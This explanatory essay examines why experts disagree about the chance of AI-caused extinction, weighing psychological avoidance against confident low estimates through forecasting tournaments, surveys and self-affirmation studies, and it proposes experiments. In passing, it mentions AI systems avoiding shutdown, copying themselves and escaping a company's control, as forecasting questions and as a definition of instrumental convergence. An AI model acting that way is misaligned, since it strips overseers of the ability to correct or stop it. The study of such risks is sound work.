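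Rosenberg and colleagues recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1 percent in the tournament and defended their figures well. They recruited another 11 people whom they expected to put it above 10 percent, mostly through staff at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk and paid for the project. Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as human extinction or a collapse in which the population stayed below a million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

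The sceptics first read a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky on why AI could make this the most important century in history. Most of them also attended three question-and-answer sessions with specialists in AI risk. Everyone debated on an online forum, and every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other side. On these calls, the pair had to summarise each other's views and look for questions whose answers would change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

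| | Sceptics, start | Sceptics, end | Worried, start | Worried, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.10% | 0.12% | 25% | 20% |
| Average | 0.54% | 0.46% | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Lowest | 0.0000001% | 0.0001% | 4% | 2.4% |
| Highest | 3% | 2% | 65% | 55% |

Five sceptics raised their estimates, four lowered them, and another raised an estimate only to correct a typing error. Six worried participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of those six attributed the change to how politicians and the public had responded to AI since GPT-4's release, rather than to the sceptics' arguments.

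The sceptics' estimate moved far less than the worried group's in percentage points, but the two changes were similar in size when expressed as odds, the chance that an event happens divided by the chance that it does not. The worried group's median fell from 25 to 20 percent, which took the odds from one third to one quarter, a cut of a quarter. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, which increased the odds by a fifth. The odds implied by the worried median were still about 200 times those implied by the sceptical median.

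The participants understood one another fairly well. In a survey at the end, each side described the other's best arguments much as the other side did. But no sceptic mentioned the worried group's argument that human survival also depends on many things all going right, as a reader pointed out in the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's online summary. This matters over a long period because people have to avoid catastrophe every year, and a risk of only about 0.3 percent a year adds up to 20 percent by 2100.

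Doubts about machine capability do not explain the gap either. The median sceptic gave a 90 percent chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100, and the median worried participant gave 88 percent. They differed over what would follow. Asked when AI would have at least as much power over humans as humans now have over other species, the median worried participant said 2045 and the median sceptic said 2450. One of the best short-term questions identified in the study was whether evaluators would discover by 2030 that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would close the gap by only about 5 percent on average.

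These results are strong evidence that the sceptics' low figures did not come from failing to look at the arguments. Other forms of avoidance are harder to rule out. A person who cannot bear to think about extinction would probably not sign up for weeks of discussion about it, even though the institute paid by the hour. Someone can also read a frightening argument carefully and then judge it too strictly. The sceptics' late dates could even be a defence, since terror management theory predicts that people push death into the far future. But their belief that the world changes slowly gave them an ordinary reason for these dates. Several also described their own figures as worryingly high, and one considered a 1 percent risk of such a disaster high.

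People also hold their ground in debates when they aren't afraid. Adversarial collaboration is a general method in which academic opponents design research together. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports scholars' answers when asked whether the process had changed anyone's beliefs. About 34 percent said that it had, 24 percent that it had not, and 41 percent gave more complicated answers. Most academic disputes presumably frighten nobody, so one would expect few people to change their minds about AI even if fear played no part.

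### Unfamiliarity with the arguments

The tournament's critics had suggested that sceptics did not know the case for concern. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, looked for this lack of knowledge among AI specialists. Of 1,090 people who received the questionnaire, 111 replied, two-thirds of them academic researchers. They rated their familiarity with certain AI safety concepts and their agreement with statements about the risk, but did not give probabilities.

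One of the concepts was instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same means, such as gaining resources and avoiding being switched off. About 63 percent of respondents had never heard of it or had heard only the name. Those who knew it better were less inclined to agree that people overstate catastrophic risks from AI, but the correlation was weak (−0.23), so familiarity accounted for about 5 percent of the variation in answers. The difference was clearer for scalable oversight, which concerns how people could supervise systems more capable than themselves. Among respondents who knew it well or fairly well, 15 percent agreed that we can always just turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41 percent of the rest.

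Field concludes that some scepticism may come from not knowing the research. The survey cannot show this, because people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about its dangers. About 9 percent of the respondents worked in AI safety. They knew its vocabulary and strongly rejected the claim that the risks are overstated, so they may have produced much of the correlation between familiarity and concern. Avoidance could also contribute, if some researchers never learned the vocabulary because the subject upset them.

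Field also randomly assigned participants to read a short passage, either a warning by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy or the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a news article that did not mention extinction. None of the passages changed opinions by a statistically significant amount, but only 87 people were left by that stage, about 22 per passage, so the test could have detected only a large change. Field suggests that people may have been defensive, but a few minutes' reading is also a weak reason for a specialist to change her mind. Newcomers at Harvard, who heard the case for over an hour, did raise their estimates.

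Low concern is also different from no concern. In Field's survey, 43 percent agreed that people overstate catastrophic risks from AI, and 77 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both.

### Money and careers

Hinton suggests that people build dangerous AI for money. He told Fortune (2026) that if he had stock options and wanted to reach a trillion dollars quickly, he would just build a huge computer and get on with it. This motive explains people's actions more directly than their beliefs about the risk. An engineer with stock options could put the risk at 20 percent and keep building, perhaps because she expects a competitor to build the same system if she doesn't.

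If money lowered people's estimates, employees of AI companies should be less worried than academics. In Field's survey, industry respondents agreed slightly more than academics that people overstate catastrophic risks (3.57 against 3.27 on a five-point scale), but were less inclined to say that AI with superhuman research ability is too far away to worry about, or that safety work wastes time. These differences are weak evidence because the survey had only about 18 industry respondents. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed a 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, although their companies depend on AI. LeCun, who worked for Meta at the time, publicly disagreed with such warnings.

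Money may affect the probabilities people state more than the ones they believe. When Hinton left Google, he said he wanted to talk about the dangers without being restricted by his ties to a large technology company. An employee who feels the same restriction and stays may give a lower figure in public than in private because she fears her employer's reaction, even if she isn't afraid of AI.

### Rounding, deference and definitions

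A figure can also become lower when others report it. Field cites a post by LeCun putting his p(doom) below 1 percent and calls this "effectively zero". *The Economics of p(doom)* gives it as "a confident 0%". Surveys can also obscure how low a figure is. The lowest range in the Harvard survey was "under 5 percent", which covers both one chance in 25 and one in a million. The initial estimates of the institute's 11 sceptics ranged from 3 percent down to one in a billion, so a label such as "low" would hide differences of more than a millionfold. Asking for odds, as in "one in how many?", would show whether people who say zero mean it.

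Other people's opinions affect many figures. Sources differ on Hinton's because he has given both about 50 percent and 10 to 20 percent. In 2024, he explained that his own view put the risk above 50 percent, and that the lower figure took other people's views into account. The lower figure is therefore well below what his own reasoning supports, but there is no sign that he chose it for comfort.

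People who defer to others can reach different figures depending on how they combine the estimates. Someone who trusts the sceptics and the worried group equally could average their final medians of 0.12 and 20 percent and get about 10 percent. Taking the midpoint on a logarithmic scale of odds, which forecasters often prefer for combining estimates, gives 1.7 percent. Rosenberg and colleagues found deference in both groups, since each said it would learn a lot from seeing its own peers change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is mainly because people take a trusted peer's change of mind as a sign of new evidence.

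Definitions explain part of the gap. In the tournament, the median superforecaster gave 0.38 percent for extinction from AI but 2.13 percent for an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years. The median AI expert gave 3 and 12 percent. When the follow-up project asked about the deaths of more than 60 percent of people, the median sceptic said 1 percent and the median worried participant 32 percent. The groups came close only on a much broader question, which covered the next thousand years and included very low human well-being as well as deaths. The sceptics gave 30 percent and the worried group 40. A sceptic who would say 0.12 percent to one question and 30 percent to another accepts that AI could go badly wrong.

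### What Bengio and Hinton say about themselves

In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* (2023), Bengio describes turning away from the risk himself. When he read a draft of *Human Compatible*, Russell's 2019 book on keeping control of advanced AI, he understood the argument intellectually but had not "fully digested" what it meant emotionally for him and his career. He went on feeling good about his work, "somehow looking the other way".

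He also had reasons at the time. He thought human-level AI was decades or centuries away, and the systems in his lab were too incompetent to seem threatening. When ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, he first looked for its failures and found some. Within a month or two he was impressed, and after GPT-4 he became 90 percent confident that human-level AI was 5 to 20 years away. He then read more about safety and concluded that nobody knew how to make such a system controllable.

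Bengio says that this was hard to accept because most people want to see their work as good. He told TIME that it was like believing you had acted well all your life and then learning that you had been building a bomb. In *AI and Catastrophic Risk*, also from 2023, he lists this difficulty and industry's commercial interests among the motives behind researchers' disagreement. The pain he describes comes more from guilt and a threatened self-image than from fear of dying. It is therefore closer to the motives tested in the climate experiment with the $20 donation, which found no significant sign of excuse-making, than to those tested in the Amsterdam experiment with electric shocks.

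His account is good evidence that a leading researcher can know the arguments, have a motive to ignore them and later recognise that he did. It is much weaker evidence that avoidance lowered his estimate. The essay gives no probability from before or after 2023, and he changed his mind after seeing new evidence that also surprised many other people. He may also remember his earlier reasons as excuses only because he no longer finds them convincing.

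Testimony also reaches the public selectively, because a researcher who once looked away and now feels alarmed has more of a story to publish than one who studied the arguments for months and stayed at 1 percent. When Bengio writes that human nature leads researchers to find comfort in reassuring arguments, he is inferring other people's motives from his own. The campaign group PauseAI goes further. In a guide, it uses him as an example of why people who build AI find its dangers hard to admit, and it attributes such reactions to denial and compartmentalisation (keeping a troubling thought apart from the rest of one's life). It adds that these people are not stupid and are not doing it on purpose, which is kind but leaves them no way to rebut the diagnosis.

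Hinton told CBS News that everything might soon change on a scale never seen before, and that "It's hard to absorb that emotionally," according to TechRadar's *The Godfather of AI is more worried than ever*. He has nonetheless stated high probabilities of catastrophe and campaigned on the subject, so his difficulty is closer to numbing than to a lowered estimate.

### The charge against high figures

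People who give high figures may have their own reasons to want them. Another commenter on the institute's summary argued that if AI safety researchers are right, they are among the most important people in history, and that stories of apocalypse and salvation have always given people a sense of meaning. The commenter thought a superforecaster would lose little by moving from 0.1 percent to 2 or 3 percent, and concluded that the worried side has more reason to be biased, though superforecasters may have some too.

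Giving a high figure could also help people find friends and work. Many of the worried participants came through the effective altruism community, whose members often discuss extinction risks and whose donors fund research on them. A researcher in that community who cut her estimate to 0.1 percent might lose her reason for doing her job and some of her friends. Bengio urges people with strong positions on both sides, including himself, to examine the emotions behind their certainty.

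Karger and colleagues report a pattern that fits such motives. The strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future, and they overestimated how high other people's long-range forecasts would be. The researchers suggest that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already thought, and did so more freely when the result was less likely to embarrass them. Either a need for meaning or ordinary attachment to a theory could produce this. The pattern would also appear if the believers were right, because most of them expect the danger to come from systems that do not exist yet. They might overestimate others' worry because their own friends are worried. The finding is not evidence about whether people choose low figures for comfort.

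The commenters also disagreed about why the worried group trusted theoretical arguments with many steps more than the sceptics did. One wondered whether the group trusts such arguments on other subjects too, since trusting them only about AI would look like special pleading. Another replied that anyone who predicts a break with precedent has to explain how it would happen, which takes more steps than pointing out that it has never happened. Researchers could test this by giving both groups equally long arguments about something unrelated, such as trade policy. The institute says it would like to know whether the difference carries over to other debates.

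Believing a high figure can be distressing too. Bengio writes that he has a young grandchild, that he finds these thoughts horrible, and that on some days he wishes he could brush them away. A person can draw meaning from a belief and still suffer from it, but his account fits badly with the idea that alarm is the more comfortable position. The worried participants also did not cling to their numbers. More than half lowered them within eight weeks, and by the end the lowest estimate in the group was 2.4 percent, just above the sceptics' highest estimate of 2 percent.

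## Telling avoidance from confident low expectation

If someone puts the chance of catastrophe at 1 percent to avoid a distressing thought, his estimate should rise once the subject stops distressing him, while a confident person's should not. A researcher can therefore reduce the distress and check whether the estimate rises, or look for other avoidant behaviour.

| What the researcher does | What an avoider should do | What a confident person should do |
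|---|---|---|
| Offers the strongest opposing case to read | Often decline | Read it as readily as other texts, unless she already knows it |
| Asks for the component probabilities | Give parts that multiply to more than his overall figure | Give parts that roughly match it |
| Pays for accurate forecasts of near-term events | Underestimate frightening events more than harmless ones | Show no such gap |
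| Asks in private and in public | Say more in private, unless he believes his low figure | Say the same in both |
| Has people affirm their values first | Raise his figure after a warning | Respond to a warning as she would have anyway |
| Offers something useful to do about the danger | Raise his figure | Keep hers |
| Records bodily stress | Report calm while his body shows stress | Be calm on both measures |

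Most of the evidence for these methods comes from health risks, so it applies to AI only in part.

### Offering the opposing case

The researcher pays people for half an hour of their time and lets them choose what to read. One of the texts makes the strongest case that AI will cause a catastrophe. She pays for the time whichever text they choose, so nobody can decline that one for being too busy.

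People do turn down frightening information, even when it is free. Yang, King and colleagues (2023), in *Evidence that Mental Contrasting Reduces Health Information Avoidance*, had 354 people fill in an online calculator for their risk of melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, and then asked whether they wanted to see the result. In the control group, 23.4 percent declined. Another group first wrote about their greatest fear if they ignored the risk, and about what they could lose. Only 12 percent of that group declined, so some of the refusals depended on the person's state of mind. The control group had listed reasons for and against learning their risk, and *Reducing Health-Information Avoidance Through Contemplation* found that making such a list on its own makes people more willing to learn it, so more of them might have declined without the list.

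Yang and colleagues write that people may decline information because it could threaten a belief, oblige them to act, or cause bad feelings. An engineer might skip the case for AI risk because accepting it would mean leaving her job, even if she feels no dread. A calm sceptic might skip it because he expects nothing new. A researcher can ask someone who declines what he has already read, and offer him an equally long case for a harmless claim he thinks is false, such as that the Moon landings were staged. If he declines both, he is probably tired of bad arguments. If he reads the Moon landing case but declines the one about AI, avoidance becomes more likely.

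Someone can read the case for catastrophic risk and still avoid it by judging it too strictly. One specialist in Field's survey complained that a passage offered "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events". Another objected that it extrapolated naively from a graph. Both criticisms could be sound, but they could also have given a frightened reader a reason to dismiss the passage. Some respondents also dropped out partway. People abandon long surveys for many reasons, but a higher dropout rate after frightening passages than after neutral ones would suggest avoidance.

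### Breaking the figure into parts

Suppose a man puts the overall chance of extinction from AI at 1 percent. On another day, a researcher asks him for four probabilities, mixed in with unrelated questions. He gives an 80 percent chance that highly capable AI arrives this century, 30 percent that it then pursues goals harmful to people, 50 percent that people then fail to stop it, and 40 percent that this failure kills everyone. Their product is 4.8 percent, nearly five times his overall figure. Avoidance could explain the gap, because each part is easier to face than the whole.

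There is little evidence for this method. *The Economics of p(doom)* also splits the risk into four probabilities and gives illustrative values that reproduce the published figures of well-known experts. Because the values were chosen to fit, they don't show whether any expert is consistent, but they illustrate how easily one can find components for any overall figure afterwards. The researcher should therefore ask for the parts separately.

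Calm people also multiply probabilities badly, but they usually overestimate the chance that a series of likely steps will all happen. In an experiment by Maya Bar-Hillel, people preferred betting on drawing a red marble seven times in a row from a bag that was 90 percent red, a 48 percent chance, to betting on drawing one red marble from a bag that was half red. An overall figure far below the product of the step probabilities is therefore more suspicious than one above it. Even so, the man may have misunderstood a conditional question, so the researcher should check how he handles a harmless chain of events, such as the steps by which his city might host the Olympics.

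An avoider can also pass this test. If he lowers each of the four parts by 30 percent, their product falls from 4.8 percent to about 1.2 percent, which closely matches his overall figure.

### Bets and near-term forecasts

A bet on extinction can work if the worried person gets the money first. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan gave Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI had not ended the world by 2030. That is a return of about 5.5 percent a year after inflation, which is attractive to someone who puts the risk at 1 percent. Someone who says 1 percent but refuses such terms may privately believe a higher figure, or may doubt that he will be repaid. An avoider who has come to believe his 1 percent would accept the bet as readily as a confident person, so betting mainly helps identify people who state a lower probability than they believe.

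A researcher can test for avoidance by asking for forecasts of paired events in the coming year that informed people consider equally likely. One event in each pair is frightening, such as an AI system copying itself out of a company's control, and the other is harmless, such as an AI system winning a translation prize. Avoiders should give lower probabilities for the frightening events. If the researcher then pays participants for accuracy, Engelmann and colleagues' results suggest that the gap will shrink only if extra effort can clear up the uncertainty, so she should also give them sources to consult.

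The comparison depends on the pairs being equally likely, which is hard to ensure. A person could also accurately forecast the coming year's events and still avoid thinking about where they might lead.

### Affirming a person's values

Self-affirmation theory, which the psychologist Claude Steele proposed in 1988, holds that people want to see themselves as moral and capable, and become defensive when something threatens this view. If they first reflect on something they value about themselves, the threat should matter less and they should judge the evidence more fairly. Sherman, Nelson and Steele tested this on health warnings in *Do Messages About Health Risks Threaten the Self?* (2000). They gave 60 women at Stanford University an article linking caffeine to fibrocystic disease, which it described as a precursor of breast cancer. Half the women then answered questions about the value they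 had ranked most important to them, and half about the one they had ranked last. The women rated on nine-point scales how far they accepted the article's conclusions.

| | Coffee drinkers | Women who didn't drink coffee |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire on least important value | 4.15 | 6.22 |
| Questionnaire on most important value | 7.23 | 5.81 |

Without the affirmation, the coffee drinkers were less convinced than the others, but with it they were more convinced and intended to cut down on caffeine much more than the other coffee drinkers did.

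But the affirmed coffee drinkers believed the article more than women who had nothing to lose by believing it. If affirmation had only removed a bias, the two groups should have believed it about equally. The researchers told participants afterwards that the evidence on caffeine was inconclusive, so the exercise had made people more willing to accept a weak claim. It could also make them more willing to accept a weak argument about AI.

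In Sherman and colleagues' second experiment, 61 sexually active students wrote for five minutes about either their most important value (the "affirmed" group) or an unimportant one, then watched a 12-minute video in which young people with AIDS described how they had caught it. In an earlier study by Morris and Swann, a similar video had made sexually experienced students think they were less at risk and virgins think they were more at risk. Affirmed students rated their own risk of HIV at 4.02 on a nine-point scale, compared with 2.78 for the others, after adjusting for how worried they had been beforehand about past exposure. Half of the affirmed students bought condoms afterwards, compared with a quarter of the others.

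The condom purchases are hard to explain as politeness on a questionnaire, but the risk ratings are weaker evidence than they seem. Before the experiment, the affirmed students already rated their risk at 3.16, compared with 2.48 for the other students. The affirmed students' rating then rose by 0.81 points and the others' by 0.23, so more than half of the final gap existed before anyone wrote an essay.

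### How well affirmation has held up

The coffee drinkers' change amounts to about two standard deviations, a very large effect based on only 28 women. A meta-analysis by Epton, Harris and colleagues (2015), *The impact of self-affirmation on health-behavior change*, found much smaller effects. Across 34 tests with 3,433 people, affirmation increased acceptance of health messages by 0.17 standard deviations, with a 95 percent interval from 0.03 to 0.31. At that size, a randomly chosen affirmed person would accept the message more than a randomly chosen unaffirmed one about 55 percent of the time. The effect on behaviour was larger, at 0.32, which is odd if affirmation works by getting people to accept the message, although the intervals overlap. The 34 tests averaged only about 100 people each, so if journals preferred significant results, the true effect on acceptance may be even smaller.

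Results outside health are less encouraging. Separate research teams tried various affirmation exercises on political attitudes, factual beliefs and conspiracy beliefs, and consistently found little effect. An affirmation exercise had worked in an earlier large experiment in schools, but a replication with the same procedures found no benefit and ruled out one larger than 0.10 standard deviations. Climate change is a closer comparison for AI because it also threatens everyone at once. *Promoting or jeopardizing lighter carbon footprints?* (van Prooijen, Sparks and Jessop) found in an experiment with 90 people that affirmation could push people further apart according to what they already believed.

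A researcher could test for avoidance in AI risk estimates by randomly assigning some people to affirm a value, giving everyone the same warning, and comparing the two groups' estimates. If avoidance is lowering the estimates, the affirmed group should give higher ones. The comparison can show that a group contains avoiders but cannot identify them, because nobody knows what a given person would have said without the exercise.

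Affirmation might also fail to relieve dread, since it targets threats to a person's self-image, such as the guilt Bengio described. But there is some evidence that it could help with dread too. In a 1993 version of Greenberg's experiment on emotionality and long life, which Sherman and colleagues review, people skewed their answers less after flattering feedback about their personality.

Other results make it uncertain whether self-affirmation would raise or lower an avoider's stated probability. Ferrer, Harris and colleagues (2011), in *Feelings of vulnerability in response to threatening messages*, found that women who drank alcohol felt more vulnerable after a strong warning about breast cancer if they had affirmed themselves first. But Ferrer, Klein and Graff (2017), in *Self-affirmation increases defensiveness toward health risk information among those experiencing negative emotions*,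 found the opposite in two national samples among people who already felt bad. Someone who dreads extinction may feel bad before reading the warning, in which case affirmation could lower the probability that the test is supposed to raise.

Affirmation can also reduce concern in people who have little reason to be defensive. When 165 women who ate seafood read a government brochure about mercury, affirmation generally raised concern among frequent eaters who tended to be defensive and lowered it among those who did not. In *Open-mindedness can decrease persuasion amongst adolescents*, teenagers who were already active became more sceptical of a demanding health message after affirming themselves. If affirmation lowers a calm sceptic's stated probability and raises an avoider's, the group average may hardly change, so researchers should also look at the spread of answers.

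### Offering something to do

According to Witte's model of fear appeals, people deny a danger when they feel unable to do anything about it. A researcher could offer half of a group a useful action, such as help in writing to a politician about AI oversight, without telling them anything more about how likely the danger is. If the model is right, avoiders who receive the offer should give higher probabilities than similar people who don't, while people who are confident that the risk is low should not change their estimates.

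The best-known climate evidence for this comes from the Berkeley experiments on dire messages, which the researchers later called underpowered. Experiments on medical results provide better evidence. In three studies, *Reducing Information Avoidance Through Affirmation* offered people their risk of an invented disease. People typically avoid such results more when the disease is untreatable, and affirming their self-worth removed this extra avoidance. Jennifer Howell, who ran the studies with James Shepperd, explains in the Association for Psychological Science's *Self-affirmation May Break Down Resistance to Medical Screening* that people avoid threatening information less if they can shift their attention from the threat to their overall sense of wellbeing. Helplessness therefore seems to make people avoid information, at least when it is a result about themselves. But the studies measured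 whether people wanted the result, and a person can avoid a result without lowering their estimate of the risk.

Participants may take the offer of an action as evidence of danger. They could reasonably raise their probability estimates because they think nobody would organise letters to politicians about a trivial danger. To check for this, the researcher could tell another group that such a campaign exists but is closed to new members. If that group's estimates rise as much, the offer worked as evidence of danger.

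### Reported calm and bodily stress

Some people say they are calm while their bodies show stress. Weinberger, Schwartz and Davidson (1979), in *Low-anxious, high-anxious, and repressive coping styles*, looked for such people among 40 male students, using two questionnaires. One measured how anxious the students said they generally were. The other, the Marlowe-Crowne scale, measures defensiveness by asking people whether they agree with flattering statements about themselves that are true of hardly anyone.

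| | Low defensiveness | High defensiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Reports little anxiety | Truly low-anxious | Repressor |
| Reports much anxiety | High-anxious | Defensive and high-anxious |

The students then responded to phrases with whatever came to mind, while the researchers recorded their heart rate, the electrical resistance of their skin and the muscle tension in their foreheads. The researchers also measured how slowly the students responded, how much they avoided the content of the phrases and how much their speech faltered. Repressors showed more stress than the truly low-anxious students on all six measures, although they had reported even less anxiety. The high-anxious students fell in between.

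Later research confirmed the mismatch but found that it depended on the setting. In *Repressive coping and verbal autonomic response dissociation* (1992), repressors' heart rates rose more than their reported distress, but only in a public condition. This suggests repressors may partly be managing how they look to others. *Repressive coping style and positive self-presentation* (2003) reviews 59 studies to compare the roles of this wish to look good and anxiety itself. Pauls and Stemmler (2003) found that repressors' emotional responses varied strongly with the situation. During anger, more defensive people had larger rises in blood pressure.

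To apply this to AI, a researcher would record people's heart rate and skin response while they read about extinction, and again while they read an equally gripping story about something else. A man who puts the probability at 1 percent and reports no fear, but shows much more stress during the extinction text, resembles a repressor. Because of the 1992 results, the researcher should run the comparison both in private and in front of others, and ask for his probability each time. A higher figure in private would show that he lowers the one he reports in front of others, but equally low figures would not show whether he is avoiding fear or is confident that the risk is low.

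Bodily signs of stress can also be misleading. A sceptic's pulse may rise because he is angry at warnings about AI that he thinks are irresponsible. A vivid description can badly frighten a person even if she rightly considers the event very unlikely, as a film about sharks frightens many people. A man who has gone numb in Lifton's sense may show no stress at all. Even when recordings detect feelings that a person doesn't report, they cannot show that those feelings lowered the probability he stated.

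### Combining the signs

None of these signs is conclusive, but together they can change how likely avoidance seems. Suppose 1,000 people give low probabilities of an AI catastrophe, and 300 of them are avoiders. Suppose also that 60 percent of the avoiders and 25 percent of the confident people decline to read the opposing case. These rates are invented, because nobody has a group of known avoiders to measure.

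On these numbers, 180 avoiders and 175 confident people decline to read the case. If the researcher knows only that a man gave a low figure and declined, the chance that he is an avoider rises from 30 percent to 180 in 355, or about 51 percent. Of the 645 people who read the case, 120 are avoiders, so the chance falls to about 19 percent for someone who reads it.

Bodily stress in someone who reports calm could serve as a second sign. If 40 percent of avoiders and 10 percent of confident people show it, and stress is unrelated to declining within each group, then 72 of the 180 avoiders who declined will show it, as will 17 or 18 of the 175 confident people who declined. A person with both signs then has about an 80 percent probability of being an avoider.

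That figure is correct only if avoidance is the only thing linking the two signs. Suppose that irritation with the subject makes confident people decline to read and also raises their heart rate. If all 70 confident people with raised stress also declined, the researcher finds 72 avoiders and 70 confident people with both signs. The chance that someone with both signs is avoiding the subject is then still 51 percent, so the second sign has added nothing. If only half of the 70 had declined, the chance would be about 67 percent. Researchers need to measure how often the signs occur together in people who are not avoiding anything, for example by running the same tests on a subject that irritates them but does not frighten them.

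The starting share matters just as much.

| Avoiders among people with low figures | Chance after declining to read | Chance after a second, independent sign |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 11% | 34% |
| 30% | 51% | 80% |
| 60% | 78% | 94% |

Among sceptics like those who spent weeks on the opposing case in the Forecasting Research Institute's project, the starting share of avoidant people should be low. Even one who showed both signs would more likely be confident than avoidant.

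### What a diagnosis leaves open

Finding out why someone holds a belief does not show that the belief is false. If a man puts the risk of extinction at 1 percent because he can't bear to think about it, the true risk may still be 1 percent or less, but his estimate should influence other people less. If he would have said 1 percent whatever he had read, his estimate carries no information about the evidence. A friend who lowered her own estimate because of his should return to her earlier one, but has no reason to go higher. A confident sceptic's estimate does carry information, and so do his arguments, which anyone can examine without knowing his feelings.

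A person's denial that he is in denial is also not proof of avoidance, because both avoiders and confident people will usually reject the diagnosis. If 95 percent of avoiders and 98 percent of confident people do so, a rejection lowers the chance of avoidance from 30 percent to about 29. It could raise the chance only if avoiders rejected the diagnosis more often than confident people, and it is hard to see why they would. A fair test needs a possible result that lowers the chance of avoidance, as reading the opposing case did in the example, where the chance fell to 19 percent.

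Researchers must also run every test on people who give high figures, since they can have motives of their own. Someone who says 60 percent may decline to read the strongest sceptical case, give component probabilities that multiply to 15 percent, or quote a lower figure in private than in front of worried colleagues. A researcher who tested only the sceptics and discarded the avoiders' answers would report a higher average. If a fifth of the people on each side held their figure for comfort, discarding both groups could leave the average unchanged.

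### A study that could count against avoidance

A preregistered experiment could test both sides with a single measure. Researchers would recruit adults, without mentioning AI, for a survey about the future. The survey would ask them anonymously for the chance that AI causes human extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 if nobody intervenes. They would answer as "one in how many". Two weeks later, the researchers would invite back those whose answers were below 5 percent or above 20 percent.

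Within each group, half would write for five minutes about their most important value, and half about a value that matters little to them. Everyone would then read the strongest case against their own figure and answer the question again. The measure would be the change in the log odds, by which a rise from 0.1 to 0.2 percent is about as large as a rise from 10 to 18 percent. If avoidance keeps low figures down, people with low figures should raise them more after writing about their most important value than after the other essay. Likewise, if comfort keeps high figures up, people with high figures should lower them more after writing about their most important value.

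The study would need about 540 people in each of the four groups, nearly 2,200 in all, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.17 standard deviations, the average effect on acceptance in Epton and colleagues' meta-analysis. The 95 percent interval would then extend about 0.12 standard deviations on either side of the estimate.

The researchers should state beforehand that if the whole interval for the low-figure group's average shift lies below 0.17 standard deviations, the result counts against avoidance as a common cause of low figures. If a fifth of the group were avoiders and affirmation moved each of them by one standard deviation, the average would shift by 0.2, so such a result would rule that out. It would not rule out one person in twenty being an avoider, which would shift the average by only 0.05.

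That conclusion holds only if the affirmation exercise works on these participants. To check this, a separate sample of drinkers should do the same exercise before reading a warning about alcohol and cancer, a setting where affirmation has previously made people feel more vulnerable. If it has no effect there, a null result for AI means little. Another sample should do the exercise and then read a persuasive case for a surprising but harmless forecast. If affirmation raises their estimates too, it makes people easier to persuade in general, and higher AI estimates would not be evidence of avoidance. The researchers should also decide in advance how to treat people who quit partway through the reading, because avoiders are the most likely to quit, and excluding them from the analysis could hide the effect.
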